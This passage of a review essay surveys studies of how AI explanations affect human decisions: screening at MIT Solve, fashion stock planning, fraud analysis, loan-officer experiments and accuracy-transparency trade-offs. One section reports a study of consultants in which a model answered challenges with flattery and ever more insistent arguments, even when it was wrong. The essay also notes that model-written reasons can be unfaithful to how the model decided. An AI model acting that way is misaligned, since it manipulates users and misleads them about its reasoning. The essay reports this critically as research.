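| Medical students, probabilities shown | Narrative | 6.0 | 6.6 | 52% | 73% |

The break-even points are rough because the underlying gains and losses are uncertain, but all are well below the accuracy of the AI that participants used. The AI also outperformed the unaided participants, so an explanation could raise their accuracy just by making them follow the AI more. With the biased X-ray model, however, following the advice makes decisions worse. A hospital can't tell whether following an AI will help or hurt without measuring the AI's accuracy on the hospital's own patients.

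GPT-4V, GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now several generations old. Newer models are more accurate, which favours showing explanations if people respond to them as they did in these experiments. People may respond differently, however, because models that write better can make their remaining errors more convincing. Participants also had no patient to answer to and, unlike practising physicians, no legal liability for mistakes.

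## Studies inside organisations

Some studies have examined AI advice inside organisations, where people use it to screen funding proposals, stock shops, read scans and catch fraudulent payments. They offer little evidence that explanations improve decisions. Written reasons made people screening proposals more likely to reject good ones, and stock planners at a fashion company did better with an algorithm they could not understand than with one they could. But only some of these studies compare the same recommendation with and without reasons, and it is often unclear which decisions were right.

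### Screening proposals at MIT Solve

MIT Solve, part of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs yearly competitions for technology-based solutions to social problems. Its 2024 competitions drew more than 2,200 applicants, and its staff usually reject about half of the applications before outside judges see the rest. Two screeners read each application separately and confer only if they disagree. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could help with this initial screening.

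The study used 48 proposals drawn at random from the 531 submitted to a challenge on health equity, and 228 people made 3,002 screening decisions about them. Seventy-two were experts, mostly Solve's own staff and reviewers. The other 156 were "community screeners": 113 business undergraduates and 43 members of a leadership programme for low-income students and recent graduates. Each person was randomly assigned to two of three conditions: no recommendation, an opaque recommendation to pass or fail the proposal on each of Solve's five criteria, or the same recommendation with a narrative explanation. Everyone could read the full application and an AI-written summary of it, so even people who saw no recommendation had some AI assistance.

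Solve's staff regard three of the criteria as objective: whether the project has at least a prototype, whether it addresses the challenge question, and whether it depends on technology. They regard the other two as subjective: whether the application is complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it is good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time.

The AI was much stricter than the screeners. Solve wanted to remove more than half of the submissions, so Lane and colleagues had the AI fail a proposal on any criterion where its confidence was below 75%, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary. The AI passed 20 of the 48 proposals (42%), while screeners without its advice passed 68%.

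This design separates the effect of the explanation from that of the recommendation. GPT-4 produced all its output before the sessions, so, unlike in the radiology experiment, the advice on a given proposal was identical in both AI conditions. Lane and colleagues acknowledge that the narratives were plausible but not necessarily faithful to how GPT-4 reached its recommendations.

| Share of decisions | No AI | Opaque recommendation | With narrative |
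|---|---|---|---|
| Screener passed the proposal | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Screener's decision matched the AI's | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Matched when the AI said pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Matched when the AI said reject, on objective criteria | 59% | about 80% | about 80% |
| Matched when the AI said reject, on subjective criteria | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Screeners without AI never saw its recommendations, so their figures are a baseline for how often screeners would agree with the AI anyway. The recommendation alone raised agreement by 19 percentage points. Adding the narrative raised it by only 2 more, which could easily be chance. The narrative made a clear difference only when the AI rejected a proposal on subjective criteria, where it raised agreement by about 12 points (p = 0.006). Experts were no less susceptible than community screeners.

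This pattern fits Fok and Weld's argument about checking. A screener who reads that a project has no prototype can look for one in the application. Searching the application can't settle whether a proposal deserves a reviewer's time, so a well-written opinion on that question can more easily persuade the screener.

Mouse clicks give some indication of how people used the reasons. When the AI rejected a proposal on subjective criteria, screeners who saw only the recommendation were more likely to reject the proposal too if they clicked more around the page. Lane and colleagues think these screeners were looking for the reason the AI had not given, and that a narrative removed the need to look. When the AI rejected a proposal on objective criteria, screeners who saw narratives were more likely to overrule it if they clicked more. However, the researchers did not control how much anyone clicked,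 so people who already disagreed with the AI may have clicked more to find support for their own view.

The time limit may also have been a factor. An on-screen timer counted down two and a half minutes for each proposal, and decisions took about as long in all three conditions. The five narratives, one for each criterion, were about 200 words each and would take roughly four minutes to read in full, so any time screeners spent on them probably left less time for the application. Without a time limit, the narratives might have replaced less of the screeners' own reading.

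### Whether the narratives led to better choices

Greater agreement with a strict AI is useful only if the additional rejections are right. To judge this, Lane and colleagues compared the screeners' decisions with experts' ratings of the same proposals. Their account of the result has changed over time:

- In the first version, from 2024, screeners with opaque recommendations chose better proposals than both the unaided screeners and those who saw narratives.
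- Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, reported that both AI conditions outperformed unaided screening, and that narratives brought no improvement in quality over opaque recommendations.
- The 2026 version credits only the opaque recommendations with better decisions. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes it as finding that narratives did not improve decisions "despite inducing higher compliance".

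The 2025 and 2026 versions therefore differ on whether narratives are better than no AI. Narratives do not outperform opaque recommendations in any of the three versions, so this is the most dependable finding.

The 2026 version also separates two kinds of error. According to Wright, narratives substantially increased the number of proposals that screeners rejected but the expert panel would have advanced. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the research, adds that the panel had four members and that narratives reduced the number of proposals that screeners passed but the panel would have rejected. When one error rises and the other falls, the net effect may be small, and whether it is positive or negative may depend on how the researchers score the decisions. That could explain why the verdict on narratives changed.

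ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, an interview with the co-author Charles Ayoubi, reports how often screeners overruled the AI when it wrongly recommended rejecting a proposal that the experts rated highly. They did so about 80% of the time when they saw only the recommendation, but adding a narrative reduced this to 40%.

Those figures probably rest on only a few proposals. The AI recommended rejecting 28 of the 48, and the rounded results from the 2024 version imply that narratives raised agreement across those 28 by between 5 and 9 points. If agreement rose by 40 points on the wrong rejections and did not fall on the right ones, the wrong rejections made up at most 9/40 of the 28, or about six proposals.

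The same figures show how easily the verdict could change. Let w be the share of the AI's rejections that were wrong. The net-gain formula, applied to these 28 proposals, becomes

net gain = (rise in agreement) − 2 × w × 40

The formula counts each wrong rejection twice, first by removing it from the rise in agreement and then by subtracting it as a new error. If agreement rises by 9 points, narratives increase accuracy when three of the 28 rejections are wrong and reduce it when four are. If agreement rises by 5 points, narratives increase accuracy when one rejection is wrong and reduce it when two are. A small benefit could therefore become a small harm if an expert panel rated one or two proposals slightly higher.

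Accuracy may also be the wrong measure for Solve, because the two kinds of screening error have different consequences. Outside judges, or a panel of experts in the final, can still reject a weak proposal that passes the first cut, but a strong proposal that fails it is out of the competition. The 2025 paper reports signs that narratives may increase the rejection of unconventional proposals with high potential, whose loss matters most in a competition for new ideas. On the other hand, Solve has more applications than it can handle, and screeners said in interviews that they tended to give proposals the benefit of the doubt.

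The experiment was closer to a laboratory study than the term "field experiment" implies. The proposals and many of the screeners were real, but about 62 people judged each proposal instead of the usual two, in sessions of 60 to 90 minutes. Wright describes all 228 screeners as experienced evaluators, although more than two-thirds were students or recent graduates. The experts' ratings are also opinions, and it may take years to learn which projects improved people's health.

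### Stock planners at a fashion company

*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) studies planners at a fashion company who decided how many of each product to send to each shop. Their decisions affected sales. Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* identifies the company as Tapestry, the owner of Coach and Kate Spade.

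For half of the decisions, the planners received a recommendation from an algorithm they could understand, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, they received one from a machine-learning model whose reasoning they could not work out, which used 16 weeks of sales and information such as promotions and holidays. When they felt very uncertain about demand, they accepted the machine-learning model's recommendations more often than those of the simple average, and they performed better with the machine-learning model. When they overruled the simple average, shops ran out of stock more often, sold fewer items and brought in less revenue.

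To find out why, DeStefano and colleagues held 31 interviews with 14 employees: ten decision-makers, two managers and two of the algorithm's developers. When the simple average gave a surprising figure, planners tried to work out what had gone wrong. They made up a story connecting recent sales to the recommendation, decided it was mistaken, and changed it. DeStefano and colleagues call this overconfident troubleshooting, because the planners believed they understood the process better than they did. They could not do the same with the machine-learning model because they had no idea how it worked.

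Anyone can understand a three-week average, so the planners probably misjudged demand rather than the algorithm. For example, a planner might correctly see that a rainy week had lowered the average, but then add far too much to compensate. Seeing an algorithm's features helped people in Balakrishnan and colleagues' demand-forecasting experiment, but they had a relevant fact that the algorithm lacked, while the planners may often have had only a theory.

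Employees also knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the opaque model, which gave them a reason to trust it that was unrelated to its opacity. People who are unsure what to do often follow others like them, which DeStefano and colleagues call social proofing. According to Brown, the researchers attribute the greater acceptance to the combination of colleagues' involvement and the planners' inability to question the model.

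The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of an explanation, because the two algorithms differed in their method, data and associated colleagues as well as in how easy they were to understand. DeStefano and colleagues describe the two as similar in performance, which makes it less likely that planners preferred one because its advice was better. But a planner who knew that a holiday was coming had good reason to distrust an average of the past three weeks, and less reason to distrust a model that took holidays into account. Another possible reading, based on Li and colleagues' model, is that planners who see the reasoning can tell that the algorithm's reasoning includes nothing they missed, and so keep their own figure.

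A cleaner experiment would give every planner the machine-learning model's recommendations but explain them to only half of the planners. Until then, the result is good evidence that understanding an algorithm can encourage people to overrule it, but weaker evidence that companies should withhold reasons. A company could also ask respected employees to help develop an algorithm that everyone can understand, which might preserve much of the trust without hiding how the algorithm works.

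Showing people the results of their decisions may work better than showing them the algorithm's reasoning. IESE Business School describes a study of a pricing tool at the clothing chain Zara, based on seven sales campaigns. Most managers were more likely to depart from the tool's prices when they had too many recommendations to check. Zara then gave managers feedback on their revenue that was easier to interpret. Managers followed the tool more often afterwards, especially those who had overruled it most. This suggests that employees who overrule advice too readily may need to see what their changes cost. It is not evidence about explanations, because the feedback did not include the tool's reasons for recommending a price.

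### Fraud analysts

Fraud detection allows a better comparison because researchers can use past transactions that the company already knows to be fraudulent or legitimate. In *How Can I Choose an Explainer?*, Jesus, Belém and colleagues (2021) asked professional fraud analysts to review real transactions with a model already in use. The analysts worked first with the transaction data alone, then added the model's risk score, and finally added a feature attribution. The researchers tested three attribution methods, including SHAP and LIME.

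The analysts were most accurate, but also slowest, when they had only the data. Adding the score made them faster but less accurate. All three kinds of explanation recovered part of the lost accuracy. If the researchers had compared explained scores only with unexplained ones, they would have reported that explanations improved accuracy and missed that analysts were more accurate without any AI. Whether a company should use the score depends on how much it values speed, which laboratory experiments seldom consider.

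Comparing the second and third stages isolates the explanation, because both stages gave analysts the same kind of score. But the stages came in a fixed order, so any improvement from practice or decline from tiredness could look like an effect of the explanations.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the earlier experiment with changes that brought it closer to the analysts' real work. They found no evidence that the same three kinds of explanation added anything useful, which weakens the favourable part of the earlier result. The two studies suggest that a benefit found with real transactions and professional analysts can still depend on how researchers set up the task.

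### Radiologists and consultants at work

Experiments show what people do with a recommendation they are given, but observing people at work shows whether they use recommendations at all. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. One diagnosed breast cancer, one diagnosed lung cancer and one estimated children's bone age. All three used AI tools that gave results without explaining them.

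The tools often disagreed with the radiologist's first opinion, which left the radiologist less certain and with no obvious way to resolve the disagreement. Only the lung cancer specialists regularly took the AI's results into account in their final diagnoses. They made an effort to relate its findings to what they saw on the scan themselves. Radiologists in the other two departments did not, and the AI had little influence on their decisions.

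Experiments can easily miss this drawback of opacity. Participants who must respond to an AI's advice on every case may follow it more when it comes without reasons, but a busy professional can ignore unexplained advice. However, the fieldwork doesn't show that reasons would have helped, because no department used the same tool with explanations, and the departments differed in both their tools and the conditions they diagnosed. The fieldwork also doesn't establish whether the radiologists who ignored the AI were wrong to do so.

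A language model can supply the reasons that those radiologists lacked, and users can ask for more. Randazzo, Joshi and colleagues studied what happened when consultants at Boston Consulting Group questioned a model's answers while working on a business case. State of AI reports that the study included more than 70 consultants and was published in February 2026. When consultants checked the model's facts, objected to its answer or pointed out an inconsistency, it often responded with more arguments for the same conclusion. It also added flattery, comparisons and unrequested analyses. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan reports that the replies became more insistent as the consultants pushed harder, even when the original answer was wrong.

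People who worry about relying on AI too much are usually advised to question it. A loan officer who doubts a fixed list of reasons only has to compare it with the file, but one who questions a language model may get a new argument each time and have to check that too. Checking against a source outside the conversation, as participants did in the fact-checking experiment, avoids this problem.

The consultant study cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the recommendation, because the model gave both in the same replies. The consultants also chose when to object, so those who met the most persuasion may have been working on the most contentious points. Other models may change their answers when users object, as models sometimes did in Zhou and colleagues' quiz experiment. That can be as unhelpful as insisting, since a user whose objection is mistaken needs the model to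 keep its answer.

### Real consequences and missing answers

Laboratory experiments rarely include colleagues or workload, but both affected how the fashion planners and Zara's managers used AI. Employees may also have to defend a decision to a manager. An explanation that works well for someone judging twelve cases alone may have little effect in an office where people have already formed opinions of the system.

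These studies are limited because organisations often record the results of only one of the possible decisions. Solve can follow the proposals it supports but learns little about how the rejected ones would have fared with its help. A lender sees whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it refused would have done so. Even sales figures are incomplete, because a shop that runs out of coats has no record of every customer who wanted one. If explanations lead people to reject more good options, as they seem to have done at Solve, an organisation may never find this out from its ordinary records.

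Organisations could fill part of this gap at modest cost. Solve, for example, could send its outside judges a small random sample of rejected proposals without telling them which had been rejected. If it also kept showing some screeners recommendations with reasons and others the same recommendations without reasons, it could estimate how many good proposals each group had turned down.

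## Experiments on whether people want to see the explanation

The screeners at MIT Solve had the AI's reasons on the page, but in many products people have to click to see them, and an explanation that nobody opens can't affect a decision. Researchers have studied the demand for explanations with two kinds of experiments. In the first, people have an AI's prediction about one case and can look at the explanation or skip it, at little or no cost. Skipping it under these conditions is called explanation avoidance. In the second, people choose between whole systems and must give up accuracy to get one they can understand.

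A loan officer might leave an explanation unopened for several reasons:

- It may reveal something unfair about a decision that the officer would like to make with a clear conscience.
- It takes time and effort to read.
- A supervisor may think less of an officer who saw the reasons and then responded to them badly.
- The officer may not realise that it would help.

The right remedy depends on why an officer skips the explanation. A shorter explanation helps if the officer is short of time, but not if the officer would rather not know what it says.

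### Moral wiggle room

Economists studied the first motive long before anyone applied it to AI. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) used two versions of a game in which one person chose how much money they and a stranger would receive.

| Choice | Chooser receives | Stranger receives, version 1 | Stranger receives, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

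Spiekermann (2013) gives the results in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*. When choosers knew they were playing version 1, 74% picked B, giving up $1 so that the stranger would get $4 more. Other choosers knew only that the two versions were equally likely. They could click a button to find out which one applied, at no cost, but 44% did not, and 86% of those who didn't click picked A. Of those who clicked and found they were in version 1, only 25% picked A.

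These figures suggest that some people who would have been generous if they had known the consequences chose not to find out. About 38% of all choosers (86% of 44%) took the extra dollar without looking, while only 26% took it when they could not avoid knowing what it cost the stranger. Dana, Weber and Kuang conclude that many people act fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Spiekermann mentions a kinder interpretation, that some people sincerely believe fairness requires less of them when they do not know the consequences.

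The basic finding has held up well. A comment by Larson and Capra (2009), also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed it in a double-blind experiment, where even the experimenters could not link choices to people. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in games of this type. It found that 40% of participants avoided easily available information about how their actions affected others, and that altruistic behaviour fell by 15.6 percentage points as a result.

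Grossman and van der Weele (2017), in *Self-Image and Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, model why a person alone at a screen would choose to stay ignorant. In the model, people learn what kind of person they are from their own choices. Someone who takes the dollar knowing that it costs a stranger $4 has to conclude that they are selfish, but if they take it without looking, they can still believe they would have done the right thing had they known.

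People also skip information for reasons other than protecting their image. In *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, Exley and Kessler (2023) added control conditions that left the game almost unchanged, except that ignorance could no longer protect a person's image. With data from 6,421 people, they found that image mattered substantially less than one might have expected. In an earlier version with 4,626 people, they reported that 66% to 81% of the avoidance remained when image could not be the cause. They found signs of laziness, inattention, confusion and a wish to avoid bad news. So when many people leave an explanation unopened, that is poor evidence that they are trying to avoid guilt. To detect that motive, an experiment needs a control condition that has the same button but removes whatever people might feel guilty about.

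### Loan decisions with a free explanation

Chan (2026) makes a comparison of this kind with AI explanations in *Preference for Explainable AI*. Chan (2025) preregistered the design in *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, planning to recruit 2,500 people online. Participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender. Two real borrowers, both unemployed, were seeking interest-free loans of $10,000, and an AI had rated one as low risk and the other as high risk. Participants could follow the AI and approve only the low-risk borrower, or override it and approve both. They knew that if the lender drew their response at random, their answers alone would decide both applications.

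Half of the participants received a fixed bonus, and the other half received a bonus only if the loans were repaid. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the research, lists the fixed bonus as $0.50 and the repayment bonus as $1.00. The repayment bonus gave participants a small financial reason to follow the AI.

Chan also varied the explanation and what participants knew about it beforehand:

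- Some always saw an explanation, some never did, and the rest could choose.
- Among those who could choose, some read a hint that the AI might use financial factors, some read a hint that it might use demographic ones, and some read no hint.
- The explanation was a vague account of how a neural network predicts risk, either alone or with a SHAP feature attribution. The attribution covered either the financial inputs only or race and gender as well.
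- In one version of the task, the borrowers' race and gender did not appear. Participants saw instead whether each borrower's phone number was odd or even.

About 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk ratings, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, which describes the December 2025 version. These figures alone do not show that people dislike explanations. A risk rating takes a second to read and bears directly on the choice, while an explanation takes longer, and people who already have the rating may feel they know enough.

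People whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to look at the prediction, but also more likely to skip the explanation. Altiorem reports that avoidance of the explanation rose by 8.8 percentage points, or 19.5%. The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports a rise of about 10 points in the condition that drew attention to fairness. The first figure probably covers all conditions, so the two need not conflict.

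The bonus's effect depended on what the explanation was about, which would not be expected if people skipped explanations only to save effort. In the 2025 version, the difference between the two pay groups almost vanished when odd and even phone numbers replaced race and gender. The 2026 version, a little more cautiously, reports that the effect "faded" when demographics were hidden or when the explanation was framed as purely financial. Both results suggest that people skipped explanations because of conscience. Those who stood to gain from following the AI were reluctant to find out that it might be discriminating.

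The difference between the two gaps is harder to measure than either gap alone, because each has its own sampling error. With 300 people in each pay group, for example, the standard error would be about 4 points for one gap and about 6 for the difference between the two. The hint about demographics may also have caused some of the avoidance, since it gave people a reason to be suspicious before they decided whether to look. Officers at a bank that gives no such hint may never think of discrimination, and would then not have this reason to avoid the explanation.

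The repayment bonus raised avoidance by 8.8 percentage points, or 19.5%, which implies that about 45% of people on fixed pay skipped the explanation, compared with about 54% of those with the bonus. These levels are approximate, because an overall viewing rate of 45% would put average avoidance nearer 55%. Roughly five-sixths of the avoidance in the bonus group would therefore have occurred without the bonus. This is similar to Exley and Kessler's result, although some people on fixed pay may also have preferred not to know.

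### What the explanation changed

People who learned that race and gender had raised the risk rating were more likely to treat the two borrowers equally. Altiorem reports an increase of 7.4 percentage points, or 40.6%, which implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%. Doubts about the AI's accuracy do not seem to explain this, because the result did not change when Chan adjusted for participants' own estimates of future performance, which they were paid to get right. Nearly three-quarters of participants still did not choose equal treatment after learning that the AI had penalised a borrower for race and gender.

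Whether this was a better decision depends on the measure. The override went against the recommendation that maximised the lender's profit, so researchers who scored participants by repayment might have judged the explanation harmful, while someone who objects to lending by race would judge it a success. Most of the experiments with reviews, puzzles and X-rays used tasks with one right answer, so this conflict could not arise in them.

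We can use the same figures to estimate roughly how much the avoidance mattered to borrowers. If the people who skipped the explanation would have responded to it like everyone else, 7.4% of them would have changed their decision after reading it. The repayment bonus causes about nine more people in every 100 to skip the explanation, so it prevents fewer than one changed decision per 100. If all 54 people in every 100 who skip it for any reason had read it, about four decisions would have changed. These estimates would be too low if people avoid explanations because they expect to change their minds, but even then the bonus could not have altered more than about nine decisions in 100. A bank worried about unread explanations might gain more by making them quick to read than by changing how it pays its officers.

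Chan's experiment also extends the idea of moral wiggle room. In the game with $6 and $1, people avoided learning what the stranger would receive. Loan officers know what a refused applicant receives, but they can avoid learning whether the refusal is unfair. Spiekermann had already argued in 2013 that people can also avoid learning facts about what someone deserves, and that such habits allow subtle racial discrimination by people who do not think of themselves as prejudiced. An AI system that displays the rating and puts the explanation one click away makes the habit easy, because loan officers can use the rating without seeing reasons that might make them uncomfortable.

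### How onlookers judge a person who chose not to know

In a later part of the main experiment, participants could punish another person who had made the "selfish" loan decision. They considered a person who had known that the AI took race into account, one who had not known, and one who could have found out but chose not to. Under the registered rules, participants could take up to the full $10 of the other person's bonus, paying one cent for each dollar they took.

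Altiorem reports that participants took 13.3% of the earnings of people who had a repayment bonus and accepted a biased recommendation. Penalties were 51.0% higher for those who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender played a part. The summary does not make clear whether this compares them with people who had no chance to know or with people who knew. If the comparison is with people who had no chance to know, participants did not accept chosen ignorance as an excuse, but if it is with people who knew, they considered chosen ignorance worse than knowingly discriminating.

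Under either reading, not having opened an explanation is a poor defence when other people can see that it was available. Participants who wanted only to look good to others should therefore have opened it if they expected others to find out. Many did not open it, which suggests that they were protecting their opinion of themselves, did not expect others to find out, or had no strong motive.

The ranking of the penalties is more informative than their size. Taking 13.3% of a $10 bonus costs the punisher little more than a cent, and people who see all three cases side by side may feel encouraged to treat them differently. A supervisor who has to discipline a colleague, and who may also benefit from profitable loans, could be much more lenient.

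### Paying for an explanation

Chan's second experiment in *Value of AI Explanations* (2025), which did not involve fairness, was planned for 1,000 people. Participants had to predict whether a past borrower had repaid a loan. The borrower's file showed a two-year gap in employment, and an AI had labelled the borrower "high risk". Participants could buy a one-line explanation naming the main feature behind the label.

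Chan used a standard auction-like procedure to measure how much participants valued the explanation. Participants state the most they would pay, the experimenter draws a price at random, and they buy at that price if it is no higher than their bid. Because the bid decides only whether they buy, not what they pay, they have no reason to bid more or less than the explanation is worth to them.

The experiment proceeded in this order:

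1. Participants bid for the explanation knowing only the AI's label and the borrower's file.
2. They received a free private note, which said that the borrower had spent the two years in an accredited training programme and had not been dismissed from a job.
3. They bid again for the same explanation.

The AI had learned from data in which such gaps usually meant that someone had lost their job. If the label was based on the gap, the note showed that the label was misleading for this borrower; otherwise, the note made little difference. So the participant needed the explanation to know how to use the note, just as the doctor in the scar example needed to know which shadow had triggered the alarm.

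A hypothetical example shows how the bid should change. Suppose a correct prediction earns $1 and the gap causes half of all such labels. Before the note arrives, the participant expects a 70% chance of default whatever the reason for the label. They will predict default with or without the explanation, so it is worth nothing to them beyond satisfying curiosity. After the note, they expect a 30% chance of default if the gap caused the label and a 70% chance if something else did. Without the explanation, they face a 50% chance of default and will be right half the time. With it, they will be right 70% of the time, so the explanation is now worth 20 cents.

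Participants' willingness to pay, as measured by their bids, instead fell by 25.6% after they received the note. It rose by 23.7% in the groups that first read a short tutorial, which walked them through the case where the gap caused the label and the case where it did not. Chan attributes the fall to a failure of contingent reasoning, meaning that people did not work through what they would do under each possible answer. Perhaps they felt the note had already explained the gap, so they had nothing left to ask.

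The note always came second, which is a weakness of the design. People may have bid less the second time because they were less curious by then. The tutorial groups went through the same order and bid more, so fading curiosity can't be the full explanation, but it could account for part of the 25.6%. Participants may also have taken the tutorial as a hint that the experimenter expected higher bids, although they were spending real money.

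To separate usefulness from curiosity, Chan planned to show half of the participants the explanation before they made their prediction and the other half only after they could no longer change it. A late explanation could satisfy curiosity but not help anyone earn a bonus. If the tutorial taught people to recognise a useful explanation, it should therefore raise bids only in the first group. An equal rise in both groups would suggest that people were responding to what the experimenter seemed to want.

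If the finding carries over to banks and hospitals, it is a problem for the usual argument for explanations. People with private information have the most to gain from seeing the AI's reasons, but in this experiment having that information made people value the reasons less. A loan officer who has just spoken to the applicant on the phone may be the least likely to open the explanation. This mistake seems easier to correct than a guilty conscience, since a short tutorial was enough to reverse it. But all participants had the same kind of borrower, one relevant note and two cases to think through, while a real file may contain thirty facts that could matter, too many for any tutorial to cover.

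### Effort and reputation

Chan's two experiments provide direct evidence on conscience and misjudged usefulness, but the evidence on effort is indirect. The many people on fixed pay who skipped the explanation may have wanted to finish quickly, which Exley and Kessler's findings on laziness and inattention make plausible. In the maze experiments described earlier, people also checked the AI's answer more when checking was easy or when a right answer paid more. A direct test would vary only the length of the explanation and measure how many people open it. Chan's design changed both content and length by adding the attributions to the vague description.

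Reputation is harder still to assess, because the people in these experiments were anonymous. Outside AI, there is some evidence that people exploit what others do not know. Spiekermann recounts an experiment by Ockenfels and Werner in which 701 members of the German public divided either €1,000 or €3,000 with a stranger. A stranger who thought the total was €1,000 would see €500 as an even split. When dividing €3,000, 14.8% gave €500 or less if the stranger would not learn the total, compared with 10.4% if the stranger would. The difference is statistically significant but not large.

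That experiment concerns looking fair, whereas the doctor in Li and colleagues' model worries about looking competent. The two concerns could have opposite effects on whether people open an explanation. A loan officer who knows that the bank records every click might open the explanation to appear conscientious. But the officer might prefer to have no explanation if overruling it or deferring to it would look like poor judgement. An experiment would have to tell some participants that an evaluator will see whether they opened the explanation, and others that the evaluator will see only their final decision.

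### Choosing between accuracy and transparency

A hospital or bank that buys or approves an AI system may face a different choice, between accuracy and transparency, because some very accurate models are too complex for anyone to follow and simpler ones may be less accurate. How often this conflict arises is disputed, and a separate method such as SHAP can produce explanations for a complex model after the fact. But the choice shows what people will give up for transparency, which Chan's experiment could not show because its button was free.

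When people are asked about explanations in isolation, they say explanations matter. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, participants rated how important it was that an AI be explainable, "even if it performs accurately", in 20 uses ranging from parole reviews to organising photographs. The median rating was 5 out of 5 for parole and 2 for photographs. Ratings did not differ significantly between AIs that made decisions themselves and AIs that only made recommendations to a person. In later studies, people valued explanations more when the stakes were higher and when the AI was rationing something scarce, such as vaccines.

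In further studies, Nussberger and colleagues asked new groups of participants to trade explainability against accuracy, using a slider that ran from a completely accurate but unexplainable AI to a completely explainable but inaccurate one. On average, participants favored accuracy. They favored it more when the stakes were high or resources were scarce, the same conditions in which participants in the earlier studies had rated explanations most important. The effect of stakes was clearer among people who compared high and low stakes directly, and very small among those who saw only one.

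The slider overstates how strongly people would favor accuracy in a real purchase, because hardly anyone would want an AI that is "not at all accurate", however good its explanations. The instructions also defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated accuracy's appeal.

van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, gave people more realistic options and much more time. In 2019, two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry, with 18 members each, heard expert witnesses and deliberated for five days. They considered three systems. One was less accurate than a human expert but could explain itself fully, one matched the expert and gave a partial explanation, and one beat the expert and gave none. Each juror voted on which system should be used in four situations.

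| Use | Full explanation, below expert accuracy | Partial explanation, expert accuracy | No explanation, above expert accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Screening job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors gave the most accurate system 86% and 92% of their votes in the two medical cases, but only 25% in recruitment and 22% in criminal justice. The stakes are high in criminal justice too, so high stakes cannot explain this pattern. The jurors' reasons suggest that they were considering what a person could do with an explanation. One group compared a kidney match to a lottery win, where the winner only needs to know that they have won. But a rejected job applicant could use the reasons to improve their chances. Explanations would also help people find and correct bias in the system.

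With 36 jurors, the exact shares mean little. The Manchester jury split evenly among the three systems for recruitment, while 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose the middle one. Jurors who have talked together for days also influence one another, so their choices are not 36 independent opinions.

### People in the role of the buyer

Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025), in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, asked 468 people, mostly in Britain, to imagine that they were responsible for selecting a system and to choose among 75% accuracy with full transparency, 85% with partial transparency, and 95% with none. Each participant considered one of four uses: diagnosing an eye disease, screening job applicants, scoring credit, or choosing offenders for a rehabilitation programme.

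Participants leaned more towards accuracy in medicine than in any other field. The odds of choosing a more accurate and less transparent system were 1.88 times as high in medicine as in hiring or credit scoring. The regression that Hunsicker and colleagues report implies that about 41% of people would choose the most accurate system in medicine and about 26% the most transparent one, compared with about 27% and 39% in hiring and credit scoring. These percentages are for people who saw performance described as an error rate and did not have to justify their choice. The field, the way performance was described and the need to justify the choice together explained only about 4% of the variation in what people chose.

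Opinion was divided in every field, and a good many people would have accepted 20 more errors in every 100 cases for a system they could understand. The medical result points in the same direction as the juries' but is far weaker. Jurors had five days of evidence, while Hunsicker and colleagues' participants spent about seven minutes on the whole study. The most accurate system the jurors considered also beat human experts, which is a more vivid advantage than 95% against 85%.

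The researchers told half of the participants that they alone were responsible for the choice and would have to justify it. The paper's summary states that this did not affect which system people chose, but in the main analysis, these participants had 1.45 times the odds of choosing a more accurate system (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 2.03, p = 0.030). Hunsicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite, that accountable people would want transparency. The effect was no longer significant when they excluded participants who could not correctly recall whether they had been accountable, so they decided not to interpret it. The result is therefore uncertain and is not good evidence that accountability makes no difference. Participants also had to justify only the purchase. Someone who expects to defend hundreds of individual refusals may place more value on having reasons to give.

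People who generally trusted machines preferred accuracy, while those who enjoyed exploring how technology works preferred transparency. Describing performance as an error rate instead of an accuracy rate did not reliably change which system people chose, but it lowered their trust in the one they chose.

All of these studies assume that a buyer knows how transparent each system is. A language model's transparency is hard to judge because the model may seem to explain every recommendation fully while giving unfaithful reasons. Participants in these studies could not choose such a system, and people who would give up accuracy for an explanation might not do so for an unfaithful one.

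### Stated and revealed preferences

At first sight, people want explanations less than they say they do. Americans in one of Nussberger and colleagues' representative samples rated the importance of understandable AI at 3.70 out of 5 on average, yet more than half of Chan's participants did not open a free explanation. The contrast is sharpest for lending, where about two-fifths of people in the buyer experiment would have accepted 20 points less accuracy for a fully transparent credit-scoring system, but many of Chan's loan officers would not spend a few seconds on an explanation.

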